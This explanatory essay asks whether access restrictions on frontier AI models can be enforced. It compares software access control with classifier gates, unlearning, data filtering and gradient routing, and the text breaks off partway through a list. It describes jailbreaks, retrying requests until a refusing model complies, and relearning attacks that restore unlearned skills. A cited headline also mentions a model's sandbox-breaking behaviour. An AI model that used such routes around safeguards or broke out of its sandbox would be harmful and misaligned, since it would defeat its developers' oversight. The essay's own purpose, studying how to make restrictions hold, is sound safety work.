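# Can Access Restrictions on Powerful AI Models Be Enforced?

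## Access restrictions and how ordinary software enforces them

On 9 June 2026, the American company Anthropic released two AI products, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, that run on the same trained model. Anyone may use Fable 5, but a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers requests that touch certain subjects, chiefly cybersecurity, biology and chemistry. Anthropic released Mythos 5 only to a small group of organisations that defend computer systems or provide infrastructure, and for them it lifted the cybersecurity safeguards, which are meant to keep people from using the model for attacks. Anthropic's launch announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, calls Mythos 5 "the same underlying model as Fable 5", and Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) describes the arrangement in the same terms.

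Anthropic has kept to this arrangement since. Its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* (2026), published in September, describes one model with "different levels of safeguards". Its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), published on 9 November, again offers Fable to everyone and Mythos to organisations that apply for it. The claim that the paired products share a model comes from Anthropic itself. However, the UK AI Security Institute and two other organisations tested the model underlying the 5.2 pair before its release, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026).

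An access restriction limits who may use a model or what they may get from it. The June release contained both kinds, since most people could not use Mythos 5 at all and users of Fable 5 could not get its full help with tasks such as finding a way into a server. Anthropic sells one model in two forms because much advanced use of it is dual use, which means that the same knowledge or skill serves both legitimate and harmful ends. A security engineer and an attacker may send the same question, so the company had to distinguish between users and between purposes. It also had to restrict a capability, which is a kind of task that a model can do whether or not anyone intended it to. Software companies have long withheld functions from some of their users, so their methods are the natural comparison.

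### Authentication, authorization and the check in between

Ordinary software enforces access restrictions through authentication and authorization. Saltzer and Schroeder, in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), define authentication as verifying the identity of the person, or other outside agent, who makes a request, and authorization as granting that person access to certain information. In their airline example, a reservation agent may make and cancel bookings for passengers whose names he can supply, while a boarding agent may also print the full passenger list for her flights. The system uses a password to authenticate the agent and a stored record of permissions to decide whether that agent is authorized to print the list.

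Neither operation works unless some mechanism applies it to each request. The classic description of such a mechanism is in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), written for the United States Air Force, which wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. Until then the Air Force had mostly relied on keeping outsiders away from the machine, but Anderson considered a malicious user who already has a legitimate account. Anderson proposed a reference monitor, a mechanism that sits between users' programs and everything those programs might reach, and checks each attempt against a list of what the user may do. One can draw the list as a table, with users and programs down the side, files and devices along the top, and the permitted actions (read, write, execute) in the cells.

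Anderson attached three conditions. Nobody may be able to tamper with the mechanism, it must run on every attempt, and it must be small enough for people to analyse and test completely, since otherwise they cannot know that it works in all cases. The study showed how severe these conditions are by applying them to a commercial system of the day, the HIS 635 computer with its operating system GCOS III. The hardware confined each program to its own area of memory, but to read or write a file, a program had to call on the operating system, most of which ran with the memory check suspended. Treating the operating system itself as the reference monitor would not have met the conditions either, because with its supporting software it came to between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, far too many to test completely. Several teams had already broken into it.

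Two further remarks in the study bear on AI models. The first is that a break-in by hired attackers, then known as tiger teams, reveals a flaw, but a failed attempt leaves the state of the system's security unknown. The second is about general-purpose use. Anderson thought the Air Force could use its existing equipment to secure a machine that only answered database queries, provided that nobody could also write programs on it, but the available protections failed when a machine was open to general-purpose use.

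Saltzer and Schroeder turned this sort of experience into design principles. Complete mediation requires a check of authority on every access to every object. They note that the system therefore needs a foolproof way to identify the source of each request, and that designers should distrust any shortcut that reuses an earlier approval, because the user's permissions may have changed since. The principle of fail-safe defaults, which they credit to E. Glaser (the chairman of Anderson's panel), denies access by default and requires the rules to list who may enter rather than who may not. They argue that this makes programmers' mistakes easier to notice. A mistake in a rule that grants permission tends to lock out somebody entitled to enter, who soon complains, while a mistake in a rule that excludes people tends to let in the wrong person, who has no reason to report it.

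Programmers have not followed all of this advice. *A Contemporary Look at Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 Design Principles* (Smith, 2012) found that some of the principles had become staples of security practice, while complete mediation and simplicity "have failed to thrive". Ordinary software therefore has gaps in its access checks, and any comparison with AI models should allow for them. But its builders have a definite account of what a correct check would be, so they can look for places where their own checks fall short.

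### A feature flag

A feature flag is a setting in a program's code that turns a function on or off for given users. Suppose a company sells a reporting tool and wants to let only paying customers export reports to a spreadsheet. The code on its server might look like this.

```python
EXPORT_ENABLED = {"free": False, "paid": True}

def handle_export(session):
    user = authenticate(session)                  # who is asking
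    if user is None:
        return "Please log in."
    if not EXPORT_ENABLED.get(user.plan, False):  # what they may do
        return "Your plan does not include exports."
    return write_csv(user.reports)
```

The top line is the flag. The function identifies who sent the request, looks up that user's plan, and only then calls `write_csv`, which produces the spreadsheet. The `False` in the lookup is a fail-safe default, so the function blocks the export if the table has no entry for the plan. If the marketing department creates a trial plan and forgets to tell the programmers, trial customers can't export, and one of them will complain. If the code listed the plans to exclude instead, those customers would get exports for free.

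A tester can check this decision exhaustively because there are only four cases: the request has no valid login, or the user has a free plan, a paid plan, or a plan that is not in the table. The tester runs each case and confirms that only the paid plan leads to `write_csv`. The content and length of the reports and the wording of the customer's request do not affect the decision.

Another programmer may have written a job that mails reports every Monday and calls `write_csv` directly, so free customers get their spreadsheets by e-mail despite the flag. This is a failure of complete mediation, and the fix is routine. Because `write_csv` has a name, the programmers can search the source code for every line that calls it, then put the check before each call or inside the function itself. Fixing these calls does not stop a customer from borrowing a colleague's password, which defeats authentication.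 And if the company ships the whole program to run on customers' own computers, a customer can change `False` to `True`, which violates Anderson's condition on tampering. The company therefore has good reason to keep the check, and the function behind it, on a server.

### How a language model produces text

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are built around a large language model, which works quite differently from the reporting tool. The model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, which are set through training rather than written by hand. In training, a computer shows the model a passage of text, has it predict what comes next, and adjusts the weights slightly so that the model would have given the actual continuation a higher probability. The computer repeats this over an enormous body of text. Further training then adjusts the same weights so that the model tends to give the kind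 of answers the developer wants.

To use the finished model, a program cuts the incoming text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and runs them through a long series of calculations with the weights. This produces one score for every token in the model's vocabulary. A standard formula converts the scores into probabilities. The probability of a token *i* with score *z<sub>i</sub>* is exp(*z<sub>i</sub>*/*T*) divided by the sum of exp(*z<sub>j</sub>*/*T*) over all tokens *j*, where *T*, the temperature, is a number that the operator chooses. For example, if the vocabulary had only three tokens and the text was "The sky is", scores of 5 for "blue", 3 for "clear" and 1 for "falling" would give probabilities of about 87%, 12% and 2% at a temperature of 1. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 would raise the probability of "blue" to about 98%.

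The program then draws a token at random according to these probabilities, a step known as sampling, adds it to the end of the text and runs the calculation again for the next token. A long answer takes thousands of repetitions of this loop. The loop and the weights are the same whether the answer is a poem or a working program. Because the draw is random, the same question can produce different answers. There are also far too many possible inputs to list. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10<sup>50</sup> possible texts of ten tokens, whereas the export function has four cases.

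Customers rarely deal with this loop directly. The developer runs the model on its own or a cloud provider's servers and provides an API, which lets other programs send text to the model and receive text back. The API is conventional software that authenticates the customer, looks up which models that customer has permission to use, passes the text on and sends the bill. The access controls described on the previous pages work here as they do in other software, so Anthropic can keep an unapproved account from calling Mythos 5 with much the same check that keeps free accounts from exporting reports.

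### Weights, service and capability

A developer that wants to restrict a model has to choose what to restrict. *Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) supplies most of the vocabulary for this choice. It describes a trained model as both information, in the form of a file that people can copy and share, and a tool that people can use. Giving people the file also gives them the tool, but a developer can keep the file and still let people use the tool in certain ways.

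The most basic restriction is to withhold the file containing the model's weights, because anyone who has it can run the model without the developer's knowledge and retrain it to remove its safeguards. The developer also cannot recall the file after releasing it. Shevlane's evidence suggests that partial restrictions work badly. Microsoft researchers published a chatbot called DialoGPT but, because its outputs were often offensive, left out the last piece of code needed to produce text from it. Some users then could not use DialoGPT at all, while others found substitute code online and could use it fully. Shevlane concludes that, for dual-use technology in general, no amount of information lets a recipient do only the beneficial things.

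A developer can restrict access to a model running on its servers by controlling who may send requests, how many they may send, and under what rules. When OpenAI offered its GPT-3 models this way, it approved users individually and sorted proposed applications into those it considered generally safe, those it prohibited, and those it would judge case by case. The developer can change such rules overnight and monitor whether customers follow them.

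The most ambitious of these aims is to restrict one capability within the service, so that a customer with an account can use the model freely except for a single kind of task. Fable 5 is an example. Anthropic also planned a version for selected biology researchers, with the biology and chemistry safeguards off and the cybersecurity safeguards still on, so the company can evidently set the safeguards separately for different customers. These settings work like feature flags for the safeguards. The model's skill in biology remains in the weights for every customer, and Anthropic restricts access to it with classifiers, separate AI systems that judge what a request is about. The export function needed no such judgement, because a request is for an export exactly when it is a call to `write_csv`.

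### What "enforced" can mean

In its most demanding sense, enforcement means making the forbidden act impossible. The free customer cannot export, and an unapproved account cannot reach Mythos 5, as far as the login system can ensure. Anderson's conditions describe what this kind of prevention requires.

In a weaker sense, a restriction is enforced if breaking it takes more time, money or effort than most people can or will spend. Saltzer and Schroeder call this the work factor and illustrate it with a four-letter password, which has 26<sup>4</sup> or 456,976 possible values. That may be enough to stop a person who must type each guess at a terminal, but a computer that tries a million guesses a second can try them all in less than half a second. The work factor therefore depends on the attacker, and a restriction that stops a casual attacker may not stop an intelligence service. Saltzer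 and Schroeder also doubted that anyone could calculate the work factor for most computer protections, since attackers usually succeed by finding a mistake in the design, and nobody can say in advance how long that will take.

With detection, the act succeeds but the developer finds out. Saltzer and Schroeder compare it to an unbreakable padlock on a flimsy filing cabinet. A thief can get at the papers only by wrecking the cabinet, which the owner will notice. They thought the method imperfect for computers, where a clever intruder can repair the damage and erase the record of it. Detection also helps only if the developer can act on what it learns. A general can draw up a new plan after learning that the enemy has the old one, but a developer cannot take back an attack program that its model has helped someone write.

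Finally, a developer can respond to a breach by withdrawing access, which Saltzer and Schroeder call revoking it. Withdrawal blocks future requests but cannot undo answers already given. It works when the model is offered as a service, but not when users have their own copy of the model file, for the reason Shevlane gives. Withdrawal can also be broad. After the June launch, Anthropic temporarily suspended access to both Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

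Developers often claim several of these at once, in different strengths for different parts of a product. Anthropic concedes in its announcement that it is "likely impossible" to rule out every universal jailbreak, a way of prompting that gets past a model's safeguards across a class of harmful requests. Its stated goal is to make such methods "sufficiently slow and costly that we can detect and prevent them" before anyone uses them on a large scale. For Fable 5's cybersecurity skills, the company therefore promises to make jailbreaking harder and to detect it, and to prevent it if detection comes in time.

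## Why a model's capability cannot be switched off

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 confirms that the two have the same weights, so any difference between them lies in the software around the model. The argument below is that a developer cannot build a switch for a capability into the model itself.

1. A switch enforces a limit on a function only if the function has its own path through the program, if the developer can disable that path without damaging the rest, and if the program can recognize a request for the function.
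2. A capability that a model has learned usually meets none of these conditions. It shares weights with other skills, users reach it through open-ended language, and the same request can serve lawful and unlawful ends.
3. The developer therefore has no switch for the capability.

The reporting tool's `write_csv` function meets every condition for being switched off, because it has a name, a programmer can disable it without losing anything except CSV export, and a request for it is a function call.

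A developer usually cannot switch off a single capability, though some learned capabilities are more separable than others. The developer can still turn off the whole service, as Anthropic did for a time in June 2026, because the service is ordinary software. The developer may also be able to weaken a skill by retraining the model, or to put a safeguard in front of the model that works most of the time.

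### Skills that share weights

Anthropic says it did not explicitly train Claude Mythos Preview, the predecessor of Mythos 5, to hack. The company gave a limited group of defenders access to the model in April 2026. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), who work at Anthropic, tested it on known flaws in the part of the Firefox browser that runs JavaScript, the programming language of web pages. Mythos Preview turned these flaws into working attacks 181 times, while an earlier model, Opus 4.6, had done so only twice in several hundred attempts. The team attributes the skill to general improvements in code, reasoning and autonomy, which also made the model better at repairing flaws.

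The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) ran its own tests and found that Mythos Preview could carry out multi-stage attacks on vulnerable networks, which supports the claim about the model's skill. The claim about its training rests on Anthropic's word, and "not explicitly" does not rule out a good deal of security-related code in the training data.

A flaw that Carlini and colleagues describe shows why attacking and repairing software draw on the same skill. It had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. The code that tracks which pieces of a network transmission have arrived checked the end of a range of data but not the start. An attacker could choose a start so far out of range that a subtraction overflowed. The system would then treat one number as both below a lower limit and above an upper one, and crash. Attacking and repairing this code both require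 noticing the missing check, so a model that could not notice it would be a worse code reviewer.

In *Decodable But Not Detachable*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and Mukherjee (2026) looked for separate parts inside three small language models with 1.5 billion to 7 billion weights. They measured the activity of the models' neurons (intermediate values computed between input and output) while the models read questions from four groups of academic subjects. They divided each neuron's average activity on one group by the sum of its averages on all four, so a neuron equally active on every group would score 25% for each. None of the 939,008 neurons scored above 60% for any group. Yet a simple statistical classifier could tell with over 85% accuracy which group a question belonged to from the pattern of activity, so the models evidently distinguished biomedicine from history without having neurons dedicated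 to either subject.

The results for languages were different. When the researchers compared English, Spanish, Chinese and program code, about 1% of neurons passed the 60% mark. In the largest model, they came close to switching off Chinese by silencing the 2% of neurons that most favoured it. Compared with silencing the same number of neurons at random, this typically cut the probability the model gave to the correct next token by a factor of about 5,000 in Chinese text, but by only about 1% in English text. Armstrong and colleagues attribute this to the training text. Chinese has its own characters, so training on it mostly adjusts weights that training on English does not, whereas questions about biology and physics share their grammar and much of their vocabulary.

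Some neurons were also specific to program code, but silencing them lowered the models' scores on school maths problems by 16 to 24 percentage points more than silencing random neurons did. The researchers did not test security skills, which a developer would have to separate from the rest of programming. They also caution that larger models may be organised differently.

### A locked key and a forbidden operation

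Suppose a school locks the square-root key on its pupils' calculators and also tells a visiting mathematician not to take square roots for them. The key has its own circuit, so the other keys still work, and a teacher can test the lock by pressing the key. The mathematician, however, has to decide which questions count as asking for a square root. One pupil asks for the side of a square with an area of 2, another for the diagonal of a square tile one unit wide, and a third for a number that gives 2 when multiplied by itself, and the answer to all three is √2. The mathematician also could not forget square roots without losing much of geometry and statistics.

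A pupil can still closely approximate √2 without the calculator's locked key, though. The pupil can guess 1.5, divide 2 by the guess and average the two numbers, which gives 1.4167. Repeating this with 1.4167 gives 1.414216, within about two millionths of √2. Most software companies can tolerate this kind of workaround. A customer on the reporting tool's free plan can copy the figures into a spreadsheet by hand, but the company loses little because it was selling the convenience of the export. A developer that restricts hacking, however, is trying to prevent the result, a working attack, so it has to worry about every wording and every series of smaller questions that could produce one.

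### A bug in somebody else's code

Some plainly worded requests are hard to judge. Carlini and colleagues began each search with a paragraph that amounted to "Please find a security vulnerability in this program." Someone who sends a model this request with a program attached might be the program's maintainer, a contractor hired by the maintainer, or a thief who plans to attack the program's users. A copyright notice in the files identifies an owner but doesn't show whether the sender has permission. Having a copy of the program doesn't show permission either if the program is open source.

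*Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (Wybitul, 2025) points out that whether an answer does harm can depend on who asks and why. The text of a request is poor evidence of both, since a liar can give the same explanation as an honest user. If a developer refuses such requests, it turns away defenders, but if it answers them, it helps attackers. Wybitul's example is a question about which features of viral surface proteins human antibodies recognise. A vaccine researcher might ask it, but so might someone who wants to alter a virus to escape the immune system, as one of a series of ordinary questions that together replace a request any safeguard would refuse.

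This difficulty would remain even if researchers could silence exactly the neurons used to find vulnerabilities, because the maintainer would lose the model's help along with the thief. The developer wants a rule such as "help only people who have permission", but whether someone has permission depends on facts outside the conversation. Wybitul therefore proposes checking the user's credentials outside the model. This replaces a judgement about purpose with one about identity, which ordinary software can make, although somebody still has to decide which answers need the check.

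### Random output and an unspecified limit

A program can behave randomly and still have an exact limit. For example, a program that simulates a die returns an unpredictable number from 1 to 6, but it never returns 7. So the fact that a language model draws its tokens at random does not by itself explain why its capability cannot be switched off.

A language model can have the opposite combination, with repeatable output but a diffuse capability. The program that runs it can skip the random draw and always take the token with the highest score, which is called greedy decoding. "The sky is" then continues with "blue" every time, and the same text produces the same answer as long as nothing else in the set-up changes. The capability is just as diffuse as before, because no single part of the model holds it and no list of inputs marks where it begins. A tester who sees the model refuse one request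 for attack code can now be sure that it will refuse that exact text tomorrow, but still knows very little about how it will respond if one word is changed.

Armstrong and colleagues used greedy decoding in their maths test, so the overlap between coding and maths skills appeared without random sampling of tokens. Randomness therefore cannot explain why the models gave so many fewer correct maths answers after losing their code neurons.

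Randomness in a model's responses also weakens restrictions. If a model refuses a request 99 times out of 100, and each attempt is independent, a user who sends it 100 times has a 63% chance of getting at least one answer. The developer can deal with this by limiting repeated attempts or by using greedy decoding, which makes the responses less varied. Randomness is a smaller problem than the inexact limit on the capability, because no comparable setting makes that limit exact.

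### Capabilities that nobody has found yet

Programmers can find a program's functions in its source code and put them behind flags that turn them on or off, but a model's developer has no list of its capabilities and has to discover them by testing. Elicitation means getting a model to show what it can do, for example with better prompts, further training, tools or more computing time. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic studies of AI, points out that a claim about a capability is only a claim about one test set-up if it leaves out how the testers elicited it. The audit cites an observation by Apollo Research, an organisation that evaluates AI models, that models which fail without tools often succeed with better support.

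Whether a model finds a flaw can depend heavily on how many times testers run it, as the OpenBSD flaw shows. Carlini and colleagues ran Mythos Preview on OpenBSD about a thousand times, for less than $20,000 in total. The run that found the flaw cost under $50, but nobody could have known in advance which run it would be, so a tester with only $50 to spend would probably have missed it.

Users can also get more out of the same weights than the developer did. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) point out in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* that an AI system's capabilities depend partly on its scaffolding, the software that connects the model to tools and other models, and on the computing power used for each answer. For example, in a test described in Anthropic's system card, several models had two hours to analyse and design sequences of RNA, a molecule related to DNA. A second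 version of the test gave them more time, a larger allowance of text and eight scored reports from earlier attempts. Mythos 5 and two other models improved on every measure except one.

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Google DeepMind, 2025) recommends testing a model with its safeguards off and with about as much effort as a motivated attacker would spend. It acknowledges that this testing has no clear stopping point, because there is always another way to improve the result. Someone may therefore discover a technique after release that shows the safeguards were too weak.

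Anthropic found an unplanned capability in its models when it tested them on a biology task. Adeno-associated viruses do not cause disease, and drug developers use their protein shells to carry gene therapies into cells. The company Dyno Therapeutics supplied 1,000 unpublished variants of one such shell, and the models had to estimate how likely each variant was to assemble correctly. They had no measured results for these variants and could submit their estimates only once. Anthropic scored the estimates by how well they separated working shells from failures, and compared the scores with that of ESM-2, a model trained on protein sequences. Mythos 5 beat ESM-2 by reasoning alone, without consulting a protein model. Anthropic reports that it had not explicitly trained its models for this task, and warns that the same capability could help somebody design a dangerous virus.

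The result is more modest than the launch announcement suggests. The announcement refers to "sophisticated models dedicated to protein tasks", but Anthropic describes the comparison in the system card as a naive application of ESM-2, so a specialist who adapted a protein model to this virus might have done better. Assembly is also the simplest trait of a viral shell to predict. Every Claude model in the test from Sonnet 4.6 onwards beat the same baseline, including Opus 4.8, which answers biology questions in Fable 5's place, so the skill did not begin with the Mythos models. Still, the case supports the argument that a capability cannot be switched off. General training had produced the skill in several models without anyone making it a goal, and a developer cannot write a rule for a particular capability before discovering it.

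However, the developer can block a whole subject, which also covers capabilities it has not found. Anthropic used to block a narrow selection of requests related to biological weapons. For Fable 5, it was no longer certain that this was enough, so it extended the restriction to most requests in biology and chemistry. As a result, the weaker model answers many harmless questions. The method also fails if a dangerous capability appears in a subject that nobody thought to block.

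### Ordinary software is breached too

This comparison may make ordinary software look more controllable than it is, since its switches also fail. Carlini and colleagues report thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. When they published in April, maintainers had fully patched fewer than 1% of the potential vulnerabilities the team had found. The OpenBSD flaw could even be called an unlisted capability, since for 27 years the system could be made to crash on command without its developers knowing.

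The difference is in what happens after the discovery. The video program FFmpeg had a flaw involving the number 65,535, which it used to mark positions in the picture that belonged to no slice (a section of a video frame). An attacker could build a frame with so many slices that one of them had that number. The program then mistook an empty position for part of that slice and wrote data where it should not have. A programmer can identify the two uses of the number, separate them, and retest the program on the same frame and on others near the limit.

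When a user tricks a model into helping with an attack, the developer can train the model to refuse that wording. But the developer has no faulty line of code to inspect and cannot work out from the weights which other wordings would succeed. Anderson's warning that a failed break-in proves little applies to both software and models, but a programmer can also reason about the code. The objection therefore shows that ordinary access checks are often weak in practice, especially where owners are slow to install repairs. A developer who wants to restrict a model's capability also has no means of repair.

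### Researchers can partly locate skills

Interpretability research, which studies how models compute their answers, poses a more serious challenge, because some results suggest that skills do have their own parts within a model. In *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models*, Bair, Xu and colleagues (2026) switched off attention heads in six models with 1 to 14 billion weights and measured which skills suffered. Attention heads are components that bring information from earlier in a text into the calculation for the next token. In a Llama model with 8 billion weights, switching off five of the 1,024 heads cut the score on school maths problems by about 41 percentage points, while the average on four general tests fell by only one. The maths score of one Qwen model fell by 60 points. Programming scores fell by 7 to 49 points, depending on the model.

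The heads were necessary for the skill but not sufficient, since models that kept only those heads performed poorly. The method also worked much less well on the knowledge that developers most want to restrict. On a test of hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, Bair and colleagues could not find heads in the same Llama model whose removal caused a large drop in the score, and the heads they did find for the three subjects overlapped. In two smaller models, silencing one head lowered the hazardous-knowledge score to about the level of guessing, but it also lowered the score on a general knowledge exam to that level. Both tests are multiple-choice, and the researchers suspect that the head helped the models handle that format and had little to do with hazardous content.

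Silencing heads can also improve a skill. Nguyen, Bair and Kolter (2026), in *Can Capability Enhancement be Localized?*, raised one small model's arithmetic score from 70.4% to 83.5% by silencing up to three heads at a time. They also proved that when a much simplified model is trained on two tasks that conflict over the same piece of input, training can concentrate the conflict in one head. Removing that head helps one task and harms the other, even though training had found the best compromise between them. The proof does not establish what happened in the real models, but it gives developers reason to retest a model's other skills after silencing a head, since some may have become weaker or stronger.

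Other work also finds that capabilities within a model are partly separate and partly overlapping. *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026), which borrows its method from the medical study of language loss, reports that language functions in models are densely entangled, but that damaging particular circuits still causes specific breakdowns. *SCALPEL* (2026) treats a skill such as arithmetic as produced by components in many layers together, and tries to remove it with small changes spread across them.

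These findings rule out the crude version of the second premise, that every skill is spread evenly through the whole model. But they have not produced a way to switch off only hazardous knowledge. The experiments of Bair, Armstrong and Nguyen all used models with 14 billion weights or fewer. Skills could be easier to separate in larger models, since Bair and colleagues found that skills were more localized in the larger models they tested.

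### Exact code around the model

A developer can surround the model with conventional code whose rules are exact. A simplified gate for cybersecurity might look like this.

```python
def handle_request(session, text):
    user = authenticate(session)
    if user is None:
        return "Please log in."
    topic = classify(text)                    # a learned judgement
    if topic == "cyber" and not user.cyber_approved:
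        return weaker_model(text)
    return strong_model(text)
```

A tester can check almost all of this code as thoroughly as the export function. If `classify` returns "cyber" and the user lacks approval, the request always goes to the weaker model. But `classify` is itself a trained model that has to recognize a kind of task in open-ended language, and the surrounding code doesn't make its labels any more certain. If `classify` labels an attack request as ordinary programming, the request goes straight to the strong model, even though every other line has worked correctly.

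Exact rules do better when code can check them without interpreting language. In AISI's tests, Mythos Preview had network access and explicit instructions to attack. Code that withheld the network connection would have prevented the model from attacking those machines itself, however its instructions were worded, although a user could still copy an attack program from its answer and run it elsewhere. A developer can restrict use further by selling a fixed-purpose product that accepts only form entries and returns only one of a few categories. Its limits can be exact for the same reason Anderson thought a machine that only answered database queries could be secured, but its customers lose the open-ended use that makes a general model worth buying.

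## Removing or locking a capability in the model's weights

Someone who has a model's weights can run it without the code that normally surrounds it, so a limit that holds everywhere has to be in the weights. Researchers have tried to build such limits into models at every stage of making them. They leave dangerous text out of the training data, confine what the model learns about a topic to certain weights that they can delete later, train a finished model until it loses a skill, or train it to show the skill only when the prompt contains a password.

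### Unlearning

Unlearning is further training that aims to remove knowledge or a skill from a finished model. The developer first collects two sets of text. The forget set contains examples of what the model should lose, such as papers on dangerous viruses, and the retain set contains examples of what it should keep. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, write one simple objective as

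*L*(*θ*) = −*L*<sub>forget</sub>(*θ*) + *L*<sub>retain</sub>(*θ*)

where *θ* stands for the model's weights. Each *L* on the right is a loss, which measures how badly the model predicts the text in that set. It is the average of −ln *p* over all the tokens, where *p* is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. If "The sky is" continues with "blue", to which the model gave 87%, the loss on that token is 0.14. If it continues with "falling", to which the model gave 2%, the loss is about 4.

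Training adjusts *θ* to make the total as small as possible. Because of the minus sign, the total falls as the model gets worse at predicting the forget set. The second term raises the total if the model also gets worse at predicting the retain set, which discourages changes that make the model worse at everything.

The first term has no lower limit, because the probability of the right token can always shrink further, so training can keep lowering the term until the whole model breaks down. *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (Barez, Fu and colleagues, 2025) lists this collapse among the drawbacks of the approach. Two common alternatives replace the first term. Maximum entropy (MaxEnt) trains the model to spread its probability evenly over the vocabulary when it reads forget text, which amounts to guessing. Representation misdirection (RMU) pushes the model's internal values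 in a random direction on forget text, while keeping them near their original values on retain text.

These methods can work very well when judged by the model's answers. After Lee and colleagues applied MaxEnt to a small model that could do arithmetic, the model correctly answered 80% of addition and subtraction problems but only 1.3% of multiplication and division problems.

### Hiding a skill and removing it

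A low score after unlearning may mean that the model has lost the skill, or only that it no longer shows it. The standard way to find out is a relearning test. Testers briefly train the model on the kind of material it was supposed to forget and measure how quickly the skill returns. For comparison, they give the same training to an oracle, a model that had never seen such material. If the unlearned model regains the skill much faster than the oracle learns it, most of the skill was still in the weights.

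Early unlearning methods did badly on this test. Barez and colleagues cite several studies in which a small amount of further training restored the lost knowledge, sometimes even when the new text was unrelated to it. They conclude that these methods typically mask a capability and leave most of its underlying mechanisms in place.

Lee and colleagues showed that a model can retain a skill while behaving almost exactly like one that never learned it. They trained one model of 100 million weights on English and Korean, and a second model of the same design, the oracle, on English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to reproduce the oracle's output probabilities on text in both languages, until the two behaved almost identically. When they next trained both on Korean, the formerly bilingual model learned it much faster. A third model, which started from random weights and was trained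 to imitate the same oracle, learned Korean about as slowly as the oracle. All three had given nearly the same answers before the Korean training, so a developer cannot establish that a skill is gone by asking the model questions.

The third model also suggested a remedy. Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another, and a new model that learns from an unlearned one copies its behaviour without inheriting its weights. This is expensive, because the developer has to train a model from scratch. Lee and colleagues therefore tested a cheaper version, which partly damages the unlearned model and then repairs it by distillation. The damaged weights are

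*θ*<sub>damaged</sub> = (1 − *α*)*θ*<sub>unlearned</sub> + *αβN*

where *N* is a set of random numbers and *β* sets their size. At *α* = 0 nothing changes, while at *α* = 1 only random numbers remain. Larger values of *α* made the skill harder to restore but the repair more expensive. At the strongest setting, the model resisted relearning as well as one trained from scratch on perfectly filtered data, for 60% to 80% of the computing cost.

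The results were more mixed on Gemma 2, an open-weight Google model with about 2 billion weights. The method slowed the return of hazardous knowledge in both biology and cybersecurity, but the model scored 4.88% lower on a general knowledge exam. Lee and colleagues suspect they did too little repair training, since they used text equal to only 0.015% of the model's original training data.

*Spectral Unlearning* (2026) proposes an unlearning method that adjusts each table of weights as a whole instead of number by number. In one test, the researchers removed a tenth of a dataset from a model and then retrained it on a small part of what they had removed. With the best version of the method, the model stayed close to one that had never seen the material. But according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), the best tamper-resistant unlearning methods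 withstand only several hundred steps of hostile retraining when other researchers test them. A step is one adjustment of the weights after the model has read a batch of text.

### Leaving the topic out of the training data

A developer can avoid the problem of hidden skills by never teaching them. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this on knowledge related to biological weapons. They had a language model extract key terms, such as "pathogen", from 24,453 scientific documents on the subject. A simple program then searched every document in the training data for those terms. About 92% of the documents contained fewer than two and were kept without further checks. The rest could go to a small classifier that judged whether a document was really about the dangerous subject or only mentioned a virus. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing used for training.

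The team then trained several models of 6.9 billion weights from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens. The strictest filter used no classifier and removed every document with two or more listed terms, about 8% of the total. The team tested the models with WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice biology questions that experts chose as a harmless stand-in for weapons knowledge. A model can score 46% on this set by always picking the longest of the four answers, so the team discarded questions that other models could answer from the answer choices alone. It also used a harder format in which the model never sees the answers side by side.

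In the harder format, the filtered models scored about the same as random guessing, and the team saw no loss in their general abilities. The filtered models withstood up to 10,000 steps of retraining on 305 million tokens of the removed kind of text, over ten times more than the best methods applied after training could withstand. Retraining on ordinary Wikipedia text did not restore the filtered models' missing knowledge, but it quickly undid circuit breaking, a method that scrambles a finished model's internal processing of dangerous text.

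Filtering whole documents is crude because a model can learn from fragments. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, recall that OpenAI's GPT-2 picked up some French from the odd French sentence in English web pages. They therefore hid individual tokens from the model and left the rest of each document in place. They tested this on models of 61 million to 1.8 billion weights, removing medicine as a stand-in for a dangerous subject. They report that a developer with unfiltered data would have needed only about one seven-thousandth of the computing to match the largest filtered model's predictions of medical text. With whole-document filtering, the fraction was about one-thirtieth.

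The slowdown grew with the size of the model, which is encouraging for larger systems. The largest model scored close to chance on two sets of medical exam questions. It lost a little of its ability in biology, the most closely related subject, and had no measurable loss elsewhere. Restoring its medical knowledge to the level of an unfiltered model took 13 times as much text as it did after RMU.

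These results concern factual knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues note that filtering out toxic text has not reliably produced models that resist writing it. They suspect that filtering suits precise facts found in a small part of the training data, but not general tendencies. Anthropic believes that Mythos Preview's hacking ability grows out of general skill in code and reasoning. If so, filtering is poorly suited to removing it, because a developer could hardly remove the training data behind that skill and still have a useful programming assistant.

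### Steering a topic into weights that can be deleted

Gradient routing depends less than filtering does on dangerous text being labelled correctly. During training, a computer calculates how a small change to each weight would affect the loss, then uses these values, called gradients, to adjust the weights. *Gradient Routing* (2024) introduced the idea of blocking some gradients depending on the text, so that a developer can choose where in the model a topic is learned.

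Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (*Beyond Data Filtering*, 2025) used an improved version to remove knowledge of biology from a model with 254 million weights trained on the English Wikipedia. The procedure has five steps.

1. Before training, the developer reserves a small part of each layer for biology. In this model it was one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 neurons.
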